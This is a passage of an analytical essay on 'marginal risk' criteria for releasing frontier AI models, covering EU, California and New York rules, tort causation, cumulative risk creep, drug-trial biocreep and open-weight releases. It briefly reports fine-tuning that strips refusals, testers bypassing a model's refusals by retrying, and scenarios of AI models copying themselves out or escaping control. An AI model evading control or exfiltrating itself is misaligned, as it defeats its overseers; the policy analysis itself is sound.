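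The provision has two weak points. A model released before July 2025 can qualify without anyone having assessed it under the Code. It is also unclear under the Code whether a model that skipped outside evaluation can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a developer could release a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, with no outside evaluation of any of them.

### Comparison with competitors under the Code

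The Code allows one direct comparison with competitors. Commitment 6, on security, exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, even if the downloadable model is unsafe. The argument is that a thief would gain little by stealing the exempt model, as with Google DeepMind's similar clause.

But the exemption is broader than that argument. Commitment 6 also covers sabotage of training and attempts by a model to copy itself out of the company's computers, and a better model on the internet prevents neither. The Code also doesn't specify whether "inferior" means worse overall or worse at every dangerous task. A model could be worse at programming than the best open-weight model but better at virology.

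The Code has no such exemption for safeguards against misuse. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues considered it unclear whether the Code therefore forbids a developer from weakening these safeguards in response to a rival's weak ones. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had been a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code.

A developer that wanted to make the comparison could find some support in the Code. It lists analysis of other models' capabilities among the ways to gather information about a risk, and the acceptance decision must take that information into account. It also calls for "appropriate" safeguards, which it defines as suitable and *necessary* for their purpose. The developer could argue that a refusal is unnecessary if the attacker will just ask another model.

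The opposite reading is probably stronger. The stated purpose of the safeguards is to keep the risks from the developer's own model acceptable, and a refusal reduces those risks even if the attacker then turns to another model. The Code also includes an exemption based on other models for security, which suggests that the drafters would have written one for safeguards if they had intended it. Its introduction says that developers will often need to adopt "at least the state of the art", which compares them with the best available practice rather than the worst.

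But a developer can avoid the question by defining its tiers by uplift over the models already available. Its model would then stay in a low tier because of rivals' models, and the developer would never have to justify weakening a safeguard. The AI Office would have to challenge how the tiers are defined.

### California's baseline for information

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Harm from separate incidents is not added together to reach these thresholds. It must come from a single incident in which the model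 gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The law doesn't define "materially contribute", but the words fit attributed risk better than added risk. A model that guided an attacker through making a weapon contributed to the attack even if another model could have done the same.

The definition introduces a baseline by excluding risk from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore disregard the risk from its model repeating instructions found in a public textbook, but not instructions whose only other source is a rival's chatbot. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists among the late amendments an exemption for information that models output.

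The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't apply to a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself. It probably doesn't cover a model that assembles a working protocol from fragments in forty papers, because the papers don't contain the protocol in a similar form. It may also not cover help with troubleshooting an attacker's failed experiment, which is hard to find in a textbook.

Its baseline can still include some AI. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so a specialised biology model might count as a source other than a foundation model. The baseline also has no date, so if somebody posts a chatbot's answer on a public website, a developer could argue that the website is now such a source.

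The law sets no acceptance criterion for how much risk is acceptable. A developer must describe in a framework how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it reviews its safeguards before release. It may then release the model at any level of risk, as long as it follows that framework. Each violation of the framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

Under California law, a developer whose framework has a competitor clause can therefore use it without breaking the framework, and a developer without one can add it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The main constraint is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban could apply to a developer that invented or exaggerated a rival's weakness, but it excludes statements made reasonably and in good faith.

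### The ban New York removed

New York came closer to an absolute criterion. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the National Law Review. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

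The table compares the New York State Senate's earlier wording with the amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026).

| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Link between model and harm | "caused or materially enabled" | "materially contribute" |
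| Rule on release | no release if the risk is unreasonable | no limit on risk; the developer must follow its own framework |

New York's amended RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk the same way California does, including the exclusion for public information. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York is already registering developers.

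The governor's objection about specificity had some merit. The word "unreasonable" sets no numerical limit, and a developer could have argued that its model did not "create" a risk that already existed. But the original bill would at least have allowed the state to object to the level of risk itself, whereas the amended law allows it to object only to a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a broken promise.

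Some legislators want to restore a limit through a bill that has been in committee since May 2026. The bill would have the state set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to Legilist's *S 10456* (2026). Applying such a standard would require some estimate of the risk. At a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say clearly how large the risk of catastrophic harm was, 張 (2026) reports in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*.

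Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### But-for causation

Victims can't sue for violations of New York's law, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's. Someone injured in an attack would have to rely mainly on tort law, the ordinary law of compensation for wrongful harm, which both states leave in place.

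A tort claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. If a pharmacist hands over the wrong pills and the patient dies of an unrelated stroke before taking any, the pharmacist was careless but didn't cause the death.

The but-for test gives a strange result when there are several sufficient causes. Suppose two careless campers each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The house would have burned without either camper's fire, so under a strict but-for test neither camper would be liable. The owner would get nothing, although a single careless camper would have had to pay. Courts depart from the test in such cases mainly to avoid this result.

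The five asbestos mines are slightly different, because it took exposure at two of them to cause the disease. Legal scholars have a test that covers both examples, the "NESS" test, under which a defendant's conduct is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Any two mines together were sufficient, and neither would have been without the other, so all five count as causes.

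Williams and colleagues think that, where courts accept such reasoning, AI developers could in principle be liable in the same way as the mines. They leave a full legal analysis to others.

### "Another model would have helped the attacker anyway"

The asbestos example is most useful against a developer whose model was one of several that an attacker actually used. Williams and colleagues suggest the case of an attacker who uses more than one model to make fake sexual images of one victim. No developer should then escape liability merely because the others' models were enough to cause the harm.

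The asbestos case is less useful if the attacker used only one model. All five mines exposed the worker to asbestos, but a rival's model that the attacker never used contributed nothing to the attack. This might seem to make the developer's position worse, since a man who shoots a traveller is still the killer even if the traveller's water was poisoned and would have killed him an hour later.

But the developer didn't carry out the attack, so the claim against it would probably be that it failed to use reasonable safeguards. The but-for question is then whether the harm would still have happened if it had used them. If the attacker would have switched to the rival's model and succeeded, the developer has a real argument that its failure didn't cause the harm. A court would have to decide whether to treat the rival's model like the second fire, even though the attacker never used it. It might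 be more willing to do so if the rival had also been careless than if the attacker's alternative was a library book.

The claimant would also have to persuade the court that the developer owed the victim a duty of care, and that the attacker's crime didn't relieve the developer of responsibility. New York's law expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible, but it doesn't require courts to accept that argument. But the state laws also require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which could make it harder for a developer to argue that a harm was unforeseeable.

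Even a strict but-for test differs from a marginal criterion, because a civil court usually decides what is more likely than not in a single case. In the earlier example of fifty would-be attackers, thirty knew about a rival's unprotected model, and the yearly risk rose from 2.96% to 4.88% when the developer of the famous model dropped its safeguards. If an attack then succeeded and nobody knew which kind of attacker was behind it, there would be a 60% chance that the attacker could have got the same help from the rival. The developer could win on that basis, even though it had added 1.92 percentage points of risk, about nineteen times the permitted increase of 0.1 percentage points.

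## How small permitted increases add up

A developer that applies a marginal criterion decides one release at a time. With a moving baseline, each accepted release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so total risk can rise a long way even if every release meets the criterion.

### Forty releases a year

Suppose each release may raise total risk by at most $\delta$. After $n$ releases, the highest total risk the rule permits is

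$$R_n = R_0 + n\delta$$

where $R_0$ is the total risk at the start. If $\delta$ is 0.1 percentage points and ten developers each make four releases a year, $n$ is 40 and the rule permits an extra 4 points a year. This calculation doesn't assume that the risks are independent, because the added risk of each release is whatever it contributes on top of everything already available.

A rule could instead limit each increase to a share $r$ of the current risk. The permitted total then compounds:

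$$R_n = R_0(1 + r)^n$$

If $r$ is 5%, forty releases can multiply total risk by $1.05^{40}$, or about seven. The table shows what each rule permits if total risk starts at 0.1%.

| | Each release may add 0.1 points | Each release may add 5% of current risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| After one year | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| After two years | 8.1% | 5.0% |
| After three years | 12.1% | 34.9% |

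The percentage rule is much stricter at first, since 5% of 0.1% is 0.005 points. Once total risk passes 2%, it becomes the looser of the two rules, so it permits the largest increases when risk is highest. Expressing increases in absolute terms, as Koessler and colleagues advise, avoids the compounding, but the permitted total still rises by 4 points every year.

These figures are ceilings. Most releases probably add less than the maximum, and some add nothing. But a developer that checks only its own latest release cannot tell how close the total is to the ceiling.

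### Splitting one large step into several small ones

Suppose a developer has a model that would add 0.5 points of risk, five times the permitted increase. If the developer releases it all at once, it fails the test. If the developer instead releases five versions over a year, each adding 0.1 points to the one before, all five pass and total risk still rises by 0.5 points. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, because frequent small upgrades are also a normal way to sell software.

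A frozen baseline limits both individual increases and their total. If the developer compares every version with the tools available at the start of the year, the second version fails because it is 0.2 points above the baseline. The developer can instead add up the increases since a fixed date and stop when the total reaches a set allowance, much as US nuclear regulators consider the cumulative effect of changes to a plant.

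Small steps are also harder to measure. Under the earlier formula for uplift trials, detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per arm, while detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 8,100. A developer that split the larger rise into five steps and tested each with 430 people per arm would have about a 10% chance of detecting the first step. If it recorded every non-significant result as zero, its running total would probably stay near zero while the success rate doubled. It should instead add up its best estimates of each step and occasionally test the newest version directly against the frozen baseline.

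Neither method works across the industry if each developer applies it only to its own models. Ten developers could each stay within 0.1 points of the frozen baseline and together add a full point.

### Krueger's objections

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks "marginal risk" mostly serves as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. He objects that a developer can reduce the marginal risk of each step by taking smaller steps while advancing at the same overall pace. If there were only one developer, a regulator could respond by limiting how fast risk may rise, but Krueger has not seen anyone propose such a limit.

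The number of developers makes this worse. Krueger points out that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, it rises by about 10%. If they continued at that pace for a year, the risk would more than triple.

He also doubts that dividing the risk among developers makes each share small enough to accept. There are between three and ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, so on a naive calculation each contributes between a tenth and a third of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

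Krueger accepts that this calculation can overstate what one developer adds. If two AI systems each escape control and either could kill everyone, the second makes no difference. The risks are also correlated, because developers use similar technology, which may prove safe or unsafe for all of them. After a commenter offered the example in which a third developer adds only 2.88 points to a risk of over 86%, Krueger conceded that his analysis had been too naive, but noted that it is more accurate when the risks are small. This is true, for example, if three developers each carry an independent 1% risk. The third then accounts for 0.98 points of the 2.97% total, almost exactly a third.

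His point about the missing rate limit is the most useful because it suggests a fix. A regulator could allow the whole industry an increase of 0.1 points a year. Divided equally among forty releases, that would be 0.0025 points each, which is far too little to measure. The regulator would therefore have to estimate the total once or twice a year instead. A rate limit would only slow the rise, however, and at 0.1 points a year, total risk would still be one point higher after a decade.

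### A sudden fall and a slow rise

Safety standards can also collapse quickly. Williams and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom", in which one developer abandons its safeguards and the others lower theirs to stay competitive, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone.

Suppose ten developers each have a model with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a serious accident with safeguards and a 0.5% chance without them. If the risks are independent and all ten use safeguards, the chance of at least one serious accident in a year is about 1%. It rises to 1.4% if the first developer drops its safeguards, and to 4.9% if the other nine follow. Each of the nine can truthfully say that its model is no more dangerous than the first developer's.

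A marginal criterion with a $\delta$ of 0.1 points would have stopped all nine followers, because each adds about 0.4 points. They pass only if they compare one model with another instead of comparing total risk with and without the change. For misuse, their argument is stronger, because attackers may already have switched to the first developer's unprotected model.

The other route is a slower one in which many developers each make a change that adds a little risk. Every change looks reasonable by itself, and nobody notices the total. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. They consider both routes plausible, but stopping each would require a different kind of oversight. In a sudden race, a government has a visible event to respond to and needs the power to intervene quickly. A slow rise may produce no such event until something goes wrong, so somebody must already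 be monitoring total risk. Public anger is also likely to come later if the risk rises gradually.

The Frontier Model Forum's warning about "risk creep" concerns this slower route, particularly models that each stay below a developer's threshold for "net new" harm. Small increases are easy to miss because a developer may treat everything below the threshold as zero. The Forum notes that developers can review their thresholds periodically, which would help if each review measured the total increase since the last one. But it also gives changes in society's risk tolerance as a reason to update thresholds. If people have become more tolerant only because they have got used to a higher risk, developers would approve the creep in their review instead of catching it.

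### Biocreep in drug trials

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When an effective treatment for a deadly disease exists, it is usually unethical to give patients in a trial a placebo. Companies therefore test the new drug against an existing one in a non-inferiority trial, which allows a small margin of lost effectiveness. That loss may be worth accepting if the new drug is safer or easier to take.

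If the new drug becomes the comparator for the next trial, a slightly less effective drug can pass that trial too. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, defines "biocreep" as the concern that successive approvals of this kind could lead to drugs no better than a placebo. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive drugs that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original treatment. Each trial compares two neighbouring drugs, so no trial shows the full 40% loss.

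*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that trials comparing stents or valves from different manufacturers often used relative margins above 1.5. If three successive products each had 1.5 times as many bad outcomes as the one before, the third would have about 3.4 times as many as the original. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* points out that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the cost of large trials.

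### How often biocreep happens in simulations

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated series of eleven trials. In the first trial, a drug beat a placebo, and patients on the placebo suffered the outcome at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Each of the ten non-inferiority trials that followed tested whether a new drug preserved at least half of the comparator's effect. They counted a drug as ineffective if the placebo rate was at most 1.1 times the rate on the drug, and ran 1,000 series for each combination of assumptions.

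| Assumption about the drugs' effects | Highest share of series with an ineffective drug approved |
|---|---|
| The same in every trial | 6.0% |
| Vary at random between trials | 13.3% |
| Decline steadily from trial to trial | 16.3% |
| Decline steadily, and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the comparator | 48% |

These are the worst results for each assumption. In many settings with constant effects, none of the 1,000 series led to an ineffective drug. The comparator's effectiveness usually fluctuated instead of falling steadily, because some new drugs were better than the old ones and a new drug became the comparator only if it appeared better.

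Biocreep became much more common when the comparator became less effective. The simulation produced this decline by cutting the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs from 95% to 45%. This could happen if patients who could benefit had already found a treatment and no longer volunteered for trials. A new drug could then match the comparator because neither had much effect. Larger trials helped less than one might expect, since the highest rate of biocreep was still 10.2% with five times as many recorded outcomes.

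In one setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined closely, series of trials that later approved an ineffective drug had started with a larger overestimate of the first drug's benefit than series that did not. Similarly, an AI developer that overestimates the baseline risk leaves room for a more dangerous model to pass.

The researchers also let the typical new drug resemble the current comparator instead of drawing it from an unchanging pool. When the drugs varied little in quality, this change could make biocreep far worse. In one setting, it raised the share of series with an ineffective drug from zero to 23%, even with the correct statistics. AI development probably resembles this setting more than the reassuring ones, because developers build on existing models and greater capability tends to bring greater risk unless safeguards improve.

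*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) used a stricter standard, counting an approval as harmful if the new drug kept too little of the comparator's benefit. An antibiotic for pneumonia, for example, might work but be meaningfully worse than the best one available. By this standard, the risk could be great even when the comparator's effect never changed. The choice of comparator also affected the risk, whereas Everson-Stewart and Emerson had found little difference between using the drug that seemed best and the one that made approval easiest. The stricter standard is closer to the concern about AI, where total risk can become unacceptable long before it reaches the worst possible level.

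### How drug regulators limit the drift

The 2015 study recommends using the best available treatment as the comparator and basing the margin on a cautious estimate of its effect. The US drug regulator, the FDA, explains how to set such a margin in its 2016 guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness*. Suppose past trials found that a drug prevented ten deaths per 100 patients compared with a placebo, with a 95% interval from six to 14. A company testing a new drug against it would normally take the low end of the interval, six, as the older drug's effect. The company would then decide how much of that effect the new drug must preserve, often half. If it must preserve half, the new drug passes only if the trial rules out three or more extra deaths per 100 patients than with the older drug.

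This procedure ties the margin to a placebo, but it works only if the old drug still has roughly its past effect. The link to placebo also weakens if each new drug becomes the comparator for the next. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, therefore recommends basing margins at least partly on trials that tested the comparator against a placebo.

Some evidence suggests that these precautions work. GAO examined 18 drugs that the FDA had approved on the basis of non-inferiority trials and found no evidence of biocreep. The FDA had checked that each drug was better than a placebo. It rejected the company's margin for Exjade, a treatment for excess iron, but concluded from the trial data that the drug would have beaten a placebo. FDA officials also said that later trials would most likely keep the old comparator unless the new drug had proved superior. Eighteen approvals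 are too few to show that biocreep never happens, but the FDA's approach addresses its cause.

For AI, the equivalent of the best available treatment is the safest comparable model, and the nearest equivalent of a placebo is a frozen baseline without modern AI. Developers that compare their models with the least safeguarded one on the market do the opposite of what the 2015 study recommends. New AI models also tend to add to the old ones instead of replacing them, a problem that drug regulators mostly avoid.

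### When the risks do not accumulate

A new release may add nothing to total risk if earlier models already created the same risk. Forty models might each add 0.1 points when compared separately with a frozen baseline. Together they add only 0.1 points if they all give the same help to the same attackers, but about 4 points if their risks don't overlap at all. A running total must count what each model adds to those already released, because summing the forty separate comparisons would count the same attacks many times. Double counting is less of a problem for accidents, which overlap only if the models share a cause of failure or one accident would make the others irrelevant.

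Better defences can also offset new risk. Suppose new models add 0.4 percentage points of risk a year, while vaccines, software repairs and other defences remove a fifth of the existing risk each year. Total risk then settles at 2%, because a fifth of 2% is 0.4 points. If the models added the full 4 points a year that the rule permits, total risk would settle at 20%. Defences therefore stop risk from rising endlessly, but it may still settle at a level that is far too high.

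Finally, a new model can lower total risk if it replaces a more dangerous one. A developer that withdraws a model with a 0.5% yearly accident risk and moves its users to one with a 0.4% risk makes the world slightly safer. The gain is less certain for misuse, because attackers may move to another company's model instead. Any gain also depends on the developer withdrawing the old model, which is impossible once people have downloaded its weights.

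## Open-weight releases and the one-way rise of the baseline

Downloaded copies of an open-weight model keep working, so the model stays in a moving baseline permanently, and the help attackers can count on almost never decreases. The risk can still fall if defenders make that help less useful.

### Why the baseline rises more easily than it falls

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to disrupt misuse, repair safeguards as people find weaknesses, and control who has access, as well as the ability to withdraw the model.

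An open-weight model can still refuse harmful requests, but further training removes the refusals. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues rewarded one of the company's own open-weight models for complying with such requests. The training cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. Attackers may not need to retrain a model at all. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusal by retrying a few times.

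A model's answers can also outlast it, because developers can use them to train other models, a method called distillation. In July 2026, the US government accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model this way from an Anthropic model, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). Distillation doesn't require the weights, so it can be used on closed models like Anthropic's. But the developer of a closed model can at least look for and block accounts that collect answers in bulk, while nobody can see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

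Each open-weight release makes the next release easier to justify. Microsoft's baseline includes current open-weight models, so a new one reduces the added risk of whatever Microsoft releases afterwards. The EU Code of Practice exempts models from its security commitment if they are inferior to a downloadable one, so a single open-weight release can remove the commitment from every weaker closed model. The commitment will not return, because the open-weight model will remain available.

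### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Developers had usually estimated the harm from such releases by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests, but this measure is of little use when anyone can remove the refusals. OpenAI instead tried to find out how much harm someone determined to misuse the larger model could do.

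Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, enough to retrain gpt-oss but not to build a similar model from scratch. They then retrained the model as this attacker might. For biology, they removed its refusals, trained it to search the web, and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

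OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the release decision, one of which was whether retraining could bring the model up to the High threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area.

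The other question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models tested, but its lead was mostly small. It scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests and was clearly ahead on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. When gpt-oss had neither the extra training nor web access, at least one other open model matched or nearly matched it on most tests. Its true lead was probably smaller than the results showed, because the researchers did not retrain the other models. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

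OpenAI probably released gpt-oss mainly because it fell below the High threshold. A rule that allowed no increase at all would have blocked gpt-oss, and OpenAI had no numerical $\delta$ with which to show that the increase was small enough. A model at High would have needed safeguards that no open-weight model can keep. Both tests favoured release, so OpenAI did not have to choose between them, and it is unclear what it would have done with a model that reached High but was no better than an open rival.

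The High threshold is also partly marginal, since OpenAI defines it by how much a model helps novices compared with the tools of 2021. In effect, OpenAI applied a marginal criterion twice, first with a fixed baseline and then with a moving one. The three open models in the second comparison, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, had all come out in the previous ten weeks.

Wallace and colleagues emphasized the comparison with existing models more than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could do little after publishing the weights. This reasoning is questionable because a developer needs a wider safety margin when mistakes are permanent, whichever criterion it uses. The researchers also warned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or Critical without a clear jump in any one release, so they advised developers to consider absolute risk.

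### How far open models trail closed ones

A few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. How soon open models reach the same level depends on how far they lag behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a public closed model first matched its score on a general index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model, but was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

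Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models' general capabilities lagged those of closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. In October 2026, Barry measured hacking ability separately in a paper for Epoch AI, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
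|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, models from most of 2025 | hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general capability | about 3 months |

Some of these estimates may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions.

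If open models trail closed ones by a constant lag, the baseline still rises as fast as the closed frontier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models has broadly held since July, while open models have improved. On three new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June.

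An open model that is no more capable than existing models can still add risk by being cheaper, so comparing capability alone is not enough. AISI estimated that one long attack attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

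The American and British governments tested the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 16 July as the model's release date and 27 July, 11 days later, as the deadline for publishing the weights. TechInformed reported that K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. According to The Decoder, K3 was well behind the leading American models but set a new high for open models, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

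Moonshot took more care with K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become better at hacking partly because general coding data contained security material. Moonshot removed security data from two stages of training and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then asked the model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

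| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

Moonshot does not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Despite the word "absolute", this is a marginal criterion with a moving baseline. The company argues that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the developers of those models can monitor and ban users, so an attacker may get less help from a better closed model than from K3.1 Pro.

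V4.1-Flash, the rival open model, is a fairer comparison. K3.1 Pro would have beaten it by 4.8 points without the data removal, but the released model scores 4.7 points below it. On this test, at least, the removal kept Moonshot from raising the level of hacking help available from open models. It also shows that a developer can reduce a dangerous ability even when more capable closed models are already on sale. But K3.1 Pro solves well over twice as many tasks as K3, Moonshot's previous best model.

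It is uncertain how long the reduction will last, because anyone with the weights can train the model on security data again. The evidence from gpt-oss is mixed. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology data in some of its training sets. Wallace and colleagues found that this made little difference to the model's biology scores, but they suggested that attackers might also gain little by putting the data back.

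### From the 2024 report to current policy

In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a report on how much risk open-weight models add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but also too little to rule them out in future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. This was a reasonable response to weak evidence, but waiting works less well for open weights than for most products, because restricting new releases later can't remove the models already released.

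American policy still leans towards openness. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. The proposal could greatly affect Chinese open-weight models if publishing weights counts as exporting them.

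### What can lower the baseline after all

Defences can reduce the risk from open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. They work against every model, and against attackers who don't use one.

Screening DNA orders could have this effect. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence will usually need to buy DNA, and the supplier can check the sequence and the customer. A model may explain how to assemble the virus, but that is little use without the material. Better detection helps later, once an outbreak has begun. If health authorities notice the outbreak sooner, fewer people die, and some attacks never reach the scale that counts as a catastrophe.

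In cybersecurity, the equivalent is fixing software flaws. Once every user has installed the fix for a flaw, a model's ability to exploit it is worthless. But publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open model, turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per release. Fixes therefore lower the baseline only if they reach users quickly.

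The lag between closed and open models can give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before open models can exploit them. AISI calls this preparation time. If the fixes take five months, a seven-month lag leaves two months to spare, but a four-month lag gives attackers a month to exploit the remaining flaws with an open model.

When an open model becomes obsolete, total risk falls only if its targets have changed too, for example because companies have replaced the software it could attack. Few attackers will still use gpt-oss in 2030, so the risk attributed to it will probably fall. But if they have switched to better open models, total risk may have risen.

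### Is irreversibility a reason to hold back?

People who favour open models value some of the properties that worry critics. Users can depend on an open model because no provider can change or withdraw it, as AISI acknowledges. They can also run it without sending private data to anyone, and safety researchers can study its parameters. Mozilla gives the example of a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for a language with almost no commercial market. Its recordings stay with the communities that provided them.

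Advocates also argue that open models help defenders. Moonshot argues that more organisations could use a cheap model on their own computers to inspect older software that seldom gets a security review. This is a real benefit, but anyone who counts only the added risk of an open model should also count only its added benefit. A bank that already has a better closed model gains little protection from K3.1 Pro, while a small organisation that can't afford a closed model, or can't send its code to another company, may gain a lot.

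Critics reply that a mistake with an open model lasts much longer. Suppose a model adds 0.5 percentage points of risk per year, and its developer discovers this after six months. If the model is closed, the developer can withdraw it, and the mistake adds about 0.25 points in total. If it is open and defences don't improve, the mistake adds about 2.5 points over five years.

The advocates' best answer is that somebody else would probably have released a similar model soon. If an equally capable open model would have appeared five months later anyway, the early release adds only about 0.2 points, even though nobody can undo it. That answer is convincing only if the second developer would have released its model regardless of the first release. If it went ahead because the first release had reduced the added risk of its own to almost nothing, the first developer is responsible for much more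 than five months of risk. The short lags show that open models catch up quickly, but we can't tell from them how many of the developers would have held back if others had.

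## Nuclear licensing: a limit on the total and a limit on each change

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US commercial reactors, has a simpler version of this problem, because each increase in risk it judges comes from one plant with one owner. An owner may later want to test some valves less often, or to run a reactor for longer while a pump is out for repair, and either change can slightly raise the risk of an accident. NRC staff consider both the size of the increase and the risk the plant already carries, following Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). Owners can use a different method if they can justify it.

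### How the NRC measures a plant's risk

Owners estimate risk with a probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a fire, work out which safety systems would then have to fail, and combine the probabilities. The guide uses two results:

- *Core damage frequency* is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the reactor's core. A frequency of 10⁻⁴ means one such accident in 10,000 years of running one reactor.
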